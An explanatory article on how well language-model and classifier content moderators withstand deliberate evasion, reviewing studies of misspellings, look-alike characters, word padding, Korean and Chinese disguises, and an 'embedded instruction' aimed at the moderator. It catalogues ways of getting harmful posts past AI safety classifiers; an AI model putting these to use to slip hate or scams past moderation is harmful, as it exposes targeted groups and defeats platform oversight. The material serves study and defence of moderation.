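# How well language-model moderators withstand posters who try to evade them

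## What is a language-model moderator, and what counts as evading it?

Content moderation means screening what people post on a website or app and removing, labelling or restricting posts that break its rules. Large platforms have long split this work between software and paid reviewers, and they now give a growing share of it to large language models, the text-processing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language-model moderator is one of these models, either general-purpose or tuned for safety work, that takes a written policy and a post as input and returns a verdict on whether the post breaks the policy.

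Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is partway through this change. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times, language models have taken over roughly half of the company's requests for human review, and Meta plans to raise that share above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year. (The Decoder dates the 50 per cent figure to 2025; a Chinese account of the same reporting, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), dates it to 2026.) Meta had been using Google's Gemini and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

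Meta expects the new systems to keep up with slang, emoji meanings and code words that change quickly and differ by region. But the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, says in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that language models still struggle with coded language, sarcasm and humour, among other things.

### One post, from the filter to the appeal

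In this example, "snarvel" is an invented insult for people from the north of an imaginary country. A user posts, "Snarvels should be driven out of this town." The platform's policy forbids both the word and calls to expel people because of where they come from. Platforms arrange their checks differently, and few posts go through all of them, but a typical route looks like this.

A keyword filter comes first. It compares the characters of the post with a list of banned strings and returns a match or no match. "Snarvel" is on the list, so the filter blocks the post or holds it for review. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) liken such tools to a digital "find and replace" and note that minor alterations easily get round them.

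A trained classifier comes next. This is a smaller model that has learned from thousands of posts labelled by people. Many are built on BERT, a language model that represents each word based on the words around it. The classifier reads the text and returns a score, such as 0.91 for hateful content, and the platform decides what to do at each level. It might remove everything above 0.95 and send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a further check. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major social media platforms.

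The language model reads the post together with the policy. It returns a verdict and often a reason, for example that the post violates the rule on expulsion because it calls for a group's removal from a town. The model is slower and more expensive than the earlier stages, so a platform may send it only some posts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that, in domains such as self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content on its own products and sends only that content to its slower reasoning model. The slower model sometimes runs after the fact so that users do not have to wait for it. If a platform copies this design, a post whose disguise lowers the classifier's score far enough never reaches the language model.

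Human reviewers judge the post using whatever context the platform shows them, such as the thread or the account's history. Their decisions also become training labels. Neumann and colleagues find that people now mostly handle edge cases, appeals and, increasingly, labelling. Meta intends to keep human reviewers for its highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

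User reports and appeals come after publication or removal. A report sends the post back for review with a reader's complaint attached. Disguising a post offers little protection against reports, since anyone who understands it can report it, although a post written for sympathetic readers may attract none. The author of a removed post, or someone whose report failed, can appeal for a second review. According to 凤凰网科技, appeals at Meta usually go to human reviewers, but neither a report nor an appeal guarantees human review. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* describes a manipulated video that ridiculed a volunteer who promoted menstrual health education. Meta automatically closed both the report and the appeal, and removed the video only after the Oversight Board got involved. The Board is now inviting public comment on questions including how to route posts to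 people when a language model makes most of the decisions.

### The policy as a prompt

A prompt is the text that a language model receives as input. Palla and colleagues call putting the moderation policy in the prompt "policy-as-prompt". In the older arrangement, policy staff write guidelines, annotators label posts according to them, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. The classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from what the labelled posts have in common, so changing a rule requires new labels and retraining. With a language model, the operator edits the prompt instead. If the platform decides to allow "snarvel" when northerners use it of themselves, the operator can, at least in principle, just add a sentence saying so, along with a few sample posts and their correct verdicts to show what the sentence means.

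In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built for this purpose, in two sizes. It takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI recommends it when a harm is new, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or a platform has too few examples to train one. The company also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform it. So the language model is not always the better classifier, even on undisguised posts.

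Putting the policy in a prompt is convenient but makes moderation less stable. A large labelled dataset spreads a policy over many examples, so one bad label does little damage, but a prompt has no such redundancy. Palla and colleagues report that small changes, such as replacing paragraphs with bullet points or altering punctuation, can significantly influence a model's output. Neumann and colleagues add that the model developer's instructions rank above the platform's policy, and that no wording of the policy can guarantee the model's behaviour, partly because of evasion tactics. One of these tactics exists only because the moderator is given its policy in a prompt. The policy and the post both reach the model as text, so a post can contain sentences that look like instructions.

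### The two conditions of evasion

A poster evades a moderator by deliberately changing a rule-breaking post so that the moderator allows it and the intended readers still understand it. Getting a post through is easy if nobody needs to understand it. A poster who replaces the insult "snarvel" with seven random letters will get past any word list, but the post will no longer carry the insult. Counting that as a successful attack penalizes the moderator for a reasonable decision.

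Readers may understand a disguised post fully, partly or not at all, and how clear it needs to be depends on whom the poster wants to reach. A harasser needs the victim to recognise the insult, while a drug seller needs only buyers to understand and would prefer that nobody else did. A code word that works for the seller can therefore be useless to the harasser. Heavier disguise tends to mean that fewer readers understand the post, a trade-off researchers have measured, which limits how much disguise a poster can use.

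Evasion can also be partial. A platform may leave a post up but show it to hardly anyone, which users call shadowbanning, and the poster then gains very little. A post can also get past one stage of moderation and be caught at another. A test that submits disguised posts to a single model and counts how many it passes therefore measures only that model. A live platform may catch more of them because it also has user reports and human review, or fewer if its classifier never forwards them to the model.

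The insult about northerners can take each of the main disguises:

| Disguise | What the user posts | What a reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Snarvels should be driven out of this town." | Nothing special |
| Misspelling | "Sn4rve1s should be driven out of this town." | Recognise the word by its shape |
| Code word | "Teapots should be driven out of this town." | Know that the group writes "teapot" for "snarvel" |
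| Visual layout | The letters of "snarvels" run down the page, one to a line, above the rest of the sentence | Read the column as a word |
| Embedded instruction | The original sentence, unchanged, with added text that addresses the moderator and seeks a favourable verdict | Ignore the addition |
| Paraphrase | "The northerners have had their time in this town and ought to be made to leave it." | Nothing special |

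These changes test different parts of the pipeline. The misspelling removes the exact string that the keyword filter matches. The embedded instruction is aimed only at the language model; it leaves the string intact, so even a crude filter would catch the post. The code word hides the target of the threat but not the threat itself, and out of context the sentence appears to be about kitchenware. The paraphrase contains no banned word and breaks the policy only because the policy also covers calls for expulsion. If the platform's rules were just a list of banned words, the paraphrase would comply with them, and allowing it would not be a miss.

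### Who disguises posts, and why

Harassers want a particular person or group to read the insult, which limits how far they can disguise it. Spammers and fraudsters care about volume and clicks, and much of their disguise lies outside the wording. One of Meta's early tests involved a fake shop that used the real logo of a sporting goods chain. The system identified it from the combination of the logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Meta says its opponents constantly change tactics in scams and illicit drug sales, and it wants AI to take over more of the reviewing in those areas. It says the new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught, but it has not published a method for that figure. Unlike a lone poster, a coordinated campaign can try many versions at once from many accounts, and losing one account sets it back little.

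Ordinary users are a very different group. They write "seggs" for sex and "unalive" for kill or suicide, often in posts that break no rule. This habit is called algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak", and it spread with TikTok, the short-video app, in the early 2020s. Drawing on interviews, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) found in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* that creators used it to avoid penalties and shadowbanning they considered unjust, on subjects that were benign but seemed unwanted on the app. Algospeak helped them avoid the penalties but often got in the way of making good videos.

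Creators mostly work out the rules by trial and error. When a video is removed, its maker changes a word and reposts it, and if the new version stays up, other users copy the spelling. Creators commonly complain that the software reacts to a word and ignores its context, so it treats a video about harassment as harassment. Some people caption videos "fake body" when they are wearing little clothing, hoping to avoid removal for nudity. The caption loosely resembles an embedded instruction because it is meant more for the moderator than for the viewer.

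It is hard to establish how often the removals are wrongful. The University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) notes that no public statistics exist on TikTok's moderation practices. It reports that creators from communities marginalised for their race, gender or sexuality have been among the most vocal about suppression, and many of its examples come from Black, transgender and queer users. These accounts are good evidence of what creators experience and believe, but weak evidence of how often posts are wrongly removed.

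News organisations also try to evade moderation. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which works in 32 languages, explains in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that videos on drug policy or extremism sometimes get flagged almost immediately. Her team responds by disguising words with symbols, numbers and asterisks. It avoids substitute words because these can be specific to one language, culture or group, so some of the broadcaster's worldwide audience might not understand them.

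Harmless algospeak falls outside the definition of evasion because the post would break no rule if written plainly. But it uses the same techniques as evasion, which limits every defence. A moderator that treats odd spelling as proof of bad intent will catch some harassers, but it will also remove posts by sex educators, support groups and news outlets that adopted the spelling because they feared removal.

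### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a platform tests a moderator on 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules.

| | Moderator removes | Moderator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator catches, here 90 of 100, or 90 per cent. The miss rate is the share it misses, 10 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly removes, 18 of 900, or 2 per cent. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 97.2 per cent. It is a poor guide because a moderator that passed every post would still score 90 per cent.

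Meta's claims about its new systems show why the distinctions matter. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, the company says the systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 per cent more actual violations. The second figure gives recall only relative to human reviewers, so the systems would catch 66 of every 100 violations if reviewers caught 60, and 99 if reviewers caught 90. "Mistakes" presumably means wrongful removals, though the statement does not define it. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems often take down posts they should leave alone and have particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English. Both complaints could be true even if the systems do better than humans on average, and the statement gives no separate figure for disguised posts.

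The usual measure of evasion by altered posts is the attack success rate, the share of those posts that pass the moderator. Researchers calculate it in different ways. Suppose a moderator catches 90 of 100 rule-breaking posts. If a tester disguises those 90 and 36 now pass, the attack success rate is 40 per cent. A stricter count includes only passing posts that human readers can still understand. If there are 27 of these, the rate is 30 per cent. If the tester instead disguises all 100 posts, and the 10 that passed before pass again, the rate is 46 per cent. All three figures describe the same moderator and the same disguise. Each also assumes a single attempt per post, whereas an adaptive evader would revise rejected posts and resubmit them.

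## How easily are keyword filters and older classifiers fooled?

A keyword filter only compares characters, so changing one character defeats it. Computers store each character as a number, such as 97 for "a" and 52 for "4". To find "snarvel" in a post, the filter compares the word's seven numbers with each run of seven in the text and reports a match only where all seven agree. The spelling "sn4rvel" agrees in only six places, so the filter misses it. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin letter on most screens but has a different number, so a word containing it can fail to match even when it looks normal to readers.

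Operators respond with broader patterns. Many filters accept regular expressions, each of which can match many different strings. If each letter of "snarvel" has two common substitutes, the word has 2,187 (3^7) possible spellings, and a single expression covers them all. That expression still misses a doubled letter, two swapped letters or a dot in the middle of the word. The operator has to loosen the pattern again for each of these.

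Looser patterns also block innocent text. A filter that looks for "butt" anywhere in a post will block "butter". If the operator makes it ignore spaces, to catch people who spell the word out letter by letter, it will also block "but then" and "but they". Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. Early swear filters often blocked the name of another English town, Penistone, too. Matching only whole words lets both names through, but also any spelling that joins the banned word to its neighbour. And no pattern can separate insults from complaints about them, so a filter that bans "snarvel" will also block "Someone called my son a snarvel today".

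### Words and letter sequences

A trained classifier uses evidence from the whole post, so it does not depend on one exact match. But it first has to turn the text into numbers, and the way older designs did this made them vulnerable to the same tricks.

Word-based classifiers keep a vocabulary of words from their training posts and replace any other word with a single marker meaning "unknown". If "snarvel" appeared in many hateful training posts, the classifier treats it as strong evidence of hate. A poster can remove that evidence by writing "sn4rvel" instead. If that spelling never appeared in training, the classifier replaces it with the same marker it uses for a rare surname.

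Character-based classifiers count short sequences of characters. The three-letter sequences in "snarvel" are sna, nar, arv, rve and vel. "Sn4rvel" still contains rve and vel, so the classifier still has some evidence of the original word. BERT falls between word-based and character-based designs, because it splits an unfamiliar word into fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The fragments of a misspelt insult may have little connection with the insult.

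### Perspective in 2017

The best-known classifier of this period is Perspective, a free service that Google and its unit Jigsaw released in early 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a toxicity score. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021).

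Almost immediately after its release, University of Washington researchers showed that small spelling changes could fool Perspective. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's demonstration page and altered the offensive words by hand, doubling or swapping letters or adding dots or spaces. The phrases' toxicity scores fell from between 79 and 91 per cent to between 2 and 20 per cent. An alteration that worked in one phrase was also likely to work in another, so a poster could keep a list of spellings to reuse.

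Nine phrases are too few to estimate an attack success rate, and Perspective did somewhat better when the researchers misspelt words at random. It also scored harmless phrases as toxic. When the researchers added "not" to the nine insults, turning "it's stupid" into "it's not stupid", the phrases still scored 65 to 84 per cent.

### Six alterations on seven classifiers

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test in *All You Need is "Love"*. They rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier papers, two character-based and five word-based, and wrote programs to alter the hateful posts in their test sets in six ways. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful). A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that catches no hateful posts scores 0.

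| Alteration | Two character-based classifiers | Five word-based classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Swapped letters | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 |
| Numbers for letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 |
| Spaces added inside words | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Common words appended | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 |
| Words typical of harmless posts appended | 0.47–0.48 | 0.01–0.50 |

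Removing the spaces did the most damage to the word-based classifiers because it turned each post into one long unknown word. Every post became the same input, so the classifiers labelled them all "not hateful". The character-based classifiers also lost some accuracy, perhaps because they had learned from character sequences that include the spaces at the beginnings and ends of words.

In the word-appending attack, the program left the hateful text intact and added between 10 and 50 unrelated words after it. These classifiers judge a post by its overall mix of words, so enough harmless ones can outweigh a clear insult. Spammers had long used the same trick against email filters. Keyword filters do not have this weakness because one match is enough, whatever the surrounding text, and Gröndahl and colleagues suggest bringing keyword methods back for that reason. Running both gives a platform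 some protection when one fails, but a poster can still both misspell the insult and pad the post.

The paper's title comes from a combined attack in which the researchers removed all the spaces and appended the word "love". The scores of all five word-based classifiers fell to 0.01 or below, while those of the character-based ones fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

Retraining on altered posts helped against some of these changes. When numbers replaced letters, the word-based classifiers recovered to between 0.33 and 0.77. However, the program always made the same substitutions, so the retrained classifiers had already seen the spellings used in the test, whereas a poster could invent new ones. Retraining did almost nothing for the word-based classifiers when the spaces were missing.

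Evasion also requires that people can still read the altered posts, and the researchers did not ask anyone to read them. They relied on psychological research showing that people can read words with swapped inner letters or numbers in place of letters. That is reasonable for a tweet with a few odd spellings, but the Wikipedia comments in their data averaged 84 words, and few readers would work through a comment that long with no spaces.

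These classifiers also did poorly on unfamiliar text, even when nobody had disguised it. The two character-based classifiers were trained on Wikipedia comments. Their F1 score, averaged over hateful and harmless posts, was 0.86 on other Wikipedia comments but between 0.24 and 0.50 on three collections of tweets.

### Perspective after its first update

Perspective had improved by the time Gröndahl and colleagues retested it. The nine altered phrases from 2017 now scored 38 to 94 per cent instead of 2 to 20. But a new alteration, removing the spaces and adding "love", brought all nine down to 37 per cent or less, and Perspective labelled anything below 40 per cent as unlikely to be toxic.

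*All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025), a student project from Virginia Tech, reached similar results. It went online in 2025, but its references end in 2019, so its results probably describe Perspective at about that time. Kahu and Ahuja also found that the 2017 examples no longer worked. They then altered 20,705 tweets and counted how many left Perspective's "toxic" band, which they set at scores above 66 per cent. Swapping letters moved 31 per cent of the tweets out of the band, replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets moved 57 per cent, and removing the spaces moved 80 per cent.

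Their headline figure is higher, at 86.8 per cent, for a combination of look-alike letters and underscores between words. It includes tweets for which Perspective returned no score because it did not recognise the language. Without those, the figure is 79.8 per cent. A platform could easily hold unscored posts for review, so counting them as evasions favours the attacker. The authors also count tweets whose scores fell only to the middle band, between 33 and 66 per cent, which many platforms would send to a second check. Their evidence that readers still understood the tweets is that their classmates unanimously said so about the examples they saw in a presentation.

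### HateCheck

These studies altered existing posts and measured the drop in performance. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) instead wrote new sentences and grouped them into tests of one ability each. They borrowed the idea from software engineering, where a functional test checks whether a program does one particular thing. HateCheck has 29 such tests and 3,728 short English sentences. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and five of those tests use altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. The researchers chose the tests after reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate.

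Five trained annotators judged every candidate sentence for HateCheck, and the researchers kept only those where at least four agreed with the intended label. This makes HateCheck better evidence on evasion than the earlier studies, since people evidently still recognised the misspelt sentences as hateful.

The researchers tested Perspective in December 2020, along with two BERT classifiers they had trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives the miss rates and includes a test of plainly spelled hate for comparison. The sentences differ from test to test, so the gaps between rows are only a rough measure of the effect of spelling.

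| Test | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of hatred | 11% | 9% | 1% |
| Swapped letters | 30% | 41% | 11% |
| Missing letters | 41% | 52% | 26% |
| Missing spaces between words | 32% | 49% | 20% |
| Added spaces between letters | 56% | 62% | 26% |
| Numbers for letters | 52% | 56% | 32% |

A fourth classifier, the commercial product SiftNinja, missed 91 per cent of all the hateful sentences, so spelling can hardly explain its failures.

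Perspective handled the misspellings best, but it wrongly flagged 52 per cent of the harmless sentences, including 84 per cent of those that quoted hate speech to condemn it. All the classifiers relied too heavily on particular words in at least some contexts, which explains why they can miss hateful posts that disguise those words and flag posts that repeat them only to object.

### "Not" and the end of Perspective

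Perspective had trouble with the word "not" for much longer than it did with the 2017 misspellings. In HateCheck it wrongly flagged 96 per cent of sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die. *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) tested the same weakness by inserting "not" before the most toxic words in 800 real comments. Perspective rated only 0.3 per cent of the altered comments as non-toxic. The paper appeared in February 2026, but its authors last consulted their web sources in April 2022, so the result probably describes the service as it was then.

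The paper calls this a negation attack, but the errors are false positives, which don't help anyone evade a moderator. The 0.3 per cent figure also exaggerates the fault, because it is calculated as if every comment became harmless once it contained "not". The paper describes comments that still contained other highly toxic words, and flagging those was correct. The HateCheck result is more reliable because annotators had confirmed that its negated sentences were harmless.

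Alexiou and Mertoguno propose a program that finds the negated part of a sentence and reverses its toxicity score. With the two best versions, 82 to 87 per cent of the altered comments passed as non-toxic. A platform that adopted the method would risk giving posters a new way to evade detection, since a comment containing "not" can still be an insult.

They also noticed that Perspective tended to give high scores to invented words with no recognisable root. Some of its resistance to misspelling may therefore have come from scoring unfamiliar words highly in general, which would most affect people who write harmless posts in algospeak. Jigsaw updated the model in 2022, but *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language.

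Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone toxicity tool has fallen. Researchers also used Perspective as a standard measurement tool, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat its closure as a loss to their field.

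Language models score far higher on HateCheck than Perspective did. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran the suite on four current models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) for *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless sentences correctly passed, was between 0.953 and 0.966, whereas Perspective's results from 2020 work out at 0.69. Much of that gap comes from the harmless sentences. The spelling tests make up only a fifth of the suite, so a model could miss almost a third of them and still reach 0.953 overall.

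Misspelt sentences do appear among the models' errors. Hy4 Preview missed 32 hateful sentences about women, nine of which had altered spelling. According to Wang and Song, it caught the same sentences when they named other groups, so the spelling alone did not cause the misses. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, and newer models may have trained on it. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three small language models on HateCheck, but could rule out earlier exposure to the test only for Flan-T5.

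## Do language models see through misspellings, leetspeak and look-alike characters?

Large language models usually recognise a misspelt English insult, because the rest of the sentence helps them work out the word. They do much worse in Chinese, where a poster can replace an offensive word with an ordinary one that sounds like it. Most of the evidence concerns models from 2024 and 2025, and in several tests it is hard to tell which mistakes the disguise caused and which the model would have made anyway.

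### From characters to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. A tokeniser might cut "snarvel" into "sn", "ar" and "vel", and "sn4rvel" into "sn", "4", "r" and "vel", though the exact pieces differ between models. Replacing the "a" with a Cyrillic "а" changes the pieces again. Because the model receives only the numbers, it cannot simply compare "snarvel" with "sn4rvel" letter by letter and find that six of the seven characters match.

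A language model can use context to interpret a disguised word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts that list according to the tokens around it. In "Sn4rvels should be driven out of this town", the other words suggest that "Sn4rvels" names a group of people. A model trained on much of the web has also processed many words with a 4 in place of an "a", and may have learned to treat them like the normal spellings. If the policy in the prompt lists "snarvel" as a banned word, the model can also compare the disguised spelling with the correct one.

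A model can sometimes reach the right verdict from the rest of the sentence, without recovering the disguised word. The example sentence calls for a group's expulsion, whoever the snarvels are. The rest of "My neighbour is a sn4rvel" provides much less evidence.

Smaller models have usually learned from less text and can store fewer rare spellings. A classifier trained on labelled posts that mostly use normal spelling also gets little information from the pieces of "sn4rvel". In a review of earlier research on language models in general, *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even slight misspellings reduce the accuracy of small and large models, but the larger ones cope better.

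A model's handling of accents, as well as its size, affects how well it resists evasion, as Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Perturbations in the Wild*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They attacked both with VIPER, a program that adds accents to letters. VIPER got 99 to 100 per cent of the posts past RoBERTa but only 1 to 13 per cent past BERT. The version of BERT they used strips accents before it tokenises the text, so it received the original words, whereas RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps the accents. When the researchers stripped the accents for RoBERTa as well, VIPER's success rate fell to between 5 and 17 per cent.

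### Three character attacks on thirteen moderators

In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen moderation systems against three standard text attacks. DeepWordBug and TextBugger make small changes to the characters in a word. TextFooler normally replaces words with synonyms, but the researchers label their version "homoglyph" (a look-alike character). They used 249 harmful sentences of up to ten words from AdvBench, a collection made for testing chatbot safety, rather than real posts.

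With DeepWordBug's misspellings, 5.2 per cent of the sentences got past Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 9.2 per cent got past GPT-4o, both general-purpose models. The figure was 32.4 per cent for Perspective and 62.3 per cent for ShieldGemma-2B, a small safety model from Google. These figures alone do not show that misspelling works better against Perspective and ShieldGemma-2B than against the general-purpose models.

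But these figures do not isolate the effect of the attack, because they seem to include sentences that would have passed unaltered. Nearly all the figures correspond to whole numbers of sentences out of 249, which suggests that the researchers counted every altered sentence that passed. ShieldGemma-9B, the larger version of the Google model, missed about 46 per cent of the hate sentences before alteration, so its evasion rate of 38.2 per cent under DeepWordBug is no evidence that the attack worked.

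For ten of the systems, Yang, Malloy and colleagues also report how many unaltered sentences each one caught, by type of harm. Because a sentence can belong to several types, these figures give only a range for the overall miss rate. The lower limit in the table assumes that misses overlap as much as possible between types, and the upper limit assumes no overlap.

| Moderator | Unaltered sentences missed (calculated limits) | Passed after DeepWordBug | Passed after TextBugger | Passed after look-alike characters |
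|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4–6% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6–9% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 12–18% | 17.3% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 12–19% | 18.5% | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14–20% | 20.1% | 18.9% | 21.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14–23% | 22.5% | 21.9% | 23.3% |
| Enkrypt AI | 19–40% | 25.7% | 24.9% | 26.9% |
| Perspective | 21–45% | 32.4% | 32.5% | 32.8% |
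| Azure AI Content Safety | 22–37% | 32.9% | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 31–73% | 38.2% | 37.8% | 38.2% |

DeepWordBug and TextBugger may have had almost no effect on any of these systems. Every result for the two attacks is within the range for unaltered sentences or less than one percentage point above it. Look-alike characters had a slightly clearer effect, adding at least two points for each of the Gemini models.

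The ranking therefore mostly reflects how well each system recognises harmful text of any kind. The best-supported finding is that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still caught at least 90 per cent of the sentences after every attack. For Perspective and ShieldGemma-9B, the limits are too wide to tell whether the attacks reduced detection substantially or not at all. The other three systems (ShieldGemma-2B, GPT-3.5 and Amazon Nova Lite 2.0) have no figures for unaltered sentences. Even the better models caught far fewer sentences when the researchers disguised the text with layout instead of spelling, so these results don't show that those models are hard to fool in general.

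### Stacked disguises in Korean

Korean script groups letters into square blocks, one for each syllable, which gives a poster more ways to disguise a word than the English alphabet does. A poster can change a consonant to a similar-sounding one, replace part of a block with a look-alike symbol, or switch the order of the syllables, and Korean readers will often still understand the word.

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces KOTOX, a dataset built from 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. The paper sorts ways of disguising Korean text into five kinds, based on sound, appearance, foreign scripts, the order and spacing of syllables, and added symbols. A program applied two, three or four kinds to each sentence. It altered the neutral sentences in the same way as the toxic ones, so a classifier could not score well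 just by flagging anything that looked odd.

The researchers trained three small classifiers on the original sentences and tested them on both versions. The table gives their F1 scores out of 100, followed by the scores after training on altered sentences instead.

| Classifier | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on altered | Trained on altered, tested on originals | Trained on altered, tested on altered |
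|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 76.7 | 65.9 | 77.2 | 71.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.9 | 70.0 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 | 89.6 |

XLM-R performed best of the three models on normal Korean but worst on disguised Korean, so its high score on clean data didn't predict how well it would handle evasion. Training on altered sentences recovered most of the lost performance without reducing performance on the originals. But the same program altered both the training and test sentences, as in Gröndahl and colleagues' retraining, so a new disguise would be harder to handle.

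Lee and colleagues also compared these classifiers with GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, after giving it five worked examples. Once trained on KOTOX, the small classifiers came close to GPT-4.1 or beat it. In a separate test, they asked GPT-4.1 to restore disguised neutral sentences to normal spelling. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how closely the character sequences match those of the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 scored 42 without examples and 53 with five. Three native speakers, who restored 500 sentences from the test set, averaged 82.

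People could evidently still read the sentences, even when several disguises were combined, but GPT-4.1 recovered much less of the wording than they did. Moderation may suffer less than one would expect from this gap, because a model can spot an insult without being able to restore the whole sentence.

### Chinese words that sound alike

Mandarin has many characters that share a pronunciation or differ only in tone. A poster can write an offensive word with the wrong characters, and readers who sound it out will understand. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this on 4,582 sentences from Chinese forums, half of them offensive. A program replaced about 30 per cent of the characters in each sentence with homophones. In a second version of the dataset, it used emoji instead.

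With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged over offensive and harmless sentences, fell from 0.80 to 0.73 on homophones and 0.75 on emoji. Three smaller language models trained on other Chinese posts started at about 0.69 or 0.70 and fell to 0.67 on homophones and 0.64 or 0.65 on emoji. They lost less than GPT-4o on homophones but about as much or more on emoji, and scored below it on both. A BERT classifier fell from 0.63 to 0.58 on homophones, and a word list caught almost nothing. All the starting scores were fairly low because the researchers had favoured harmless sentences that contained swear words.

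*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* by Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) reports much larger drops. They took about 2,500 toxic sentences and altered each in eight ways, discarding any result that human raters found hard to read. One way was character splitting. Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are characters themselves, so a poster can write the parts side by side, like writing "vv" for "w" in English. For five of the nine models they tested, the table gives the share of toxic sentences each caught, again with instructions in Chinese.

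| Model | Unaltered | Split characters | Homophones |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92% | 67% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 59% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 56% | 39% |
| Qwen-turbo | 91% | 83% | 68% |

The two studies' results may differ because the studies altered different words. Yang, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pick out the toxic words and altered those, whereas the ToxiCloakCN program replaced any word listed in a general dictionary of homophones. A real poster would presumably also focus on the words most likely to get the post removed.

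The language of the prompt also mattered. With an English prompt, GPT-4o caught 77 per cent of the unaltered sentences, 40 per cent of those with split characters and 21 per cent of those with homophones. A platform that applies an English-language policy to Chinese posts could therefore be far easier to evade than tests with Chinese prompts suggest.

A model can also catch a disguised post without understanding it. GPT-4o flagged 81 per cent of toxic sentences when the offensive words were in the simplified characters of mainland China, and 94 per cent when they were in traditional characters. It may have treated the unusual writing as a warning sign, but the researchers did not alter any harmless sentences, so their data cannot show whether it did. When they trained GPT-4o-mini on ten disguised examples, its detection rate for split characters rose from 59 to 98 per cent, but the share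 of ordinary harmless sentences it flagged also rose, from 3 to 31 per cent. Native speakers who checked its interpretations found that it had misread 74 per cent of the split-character cases they examined.

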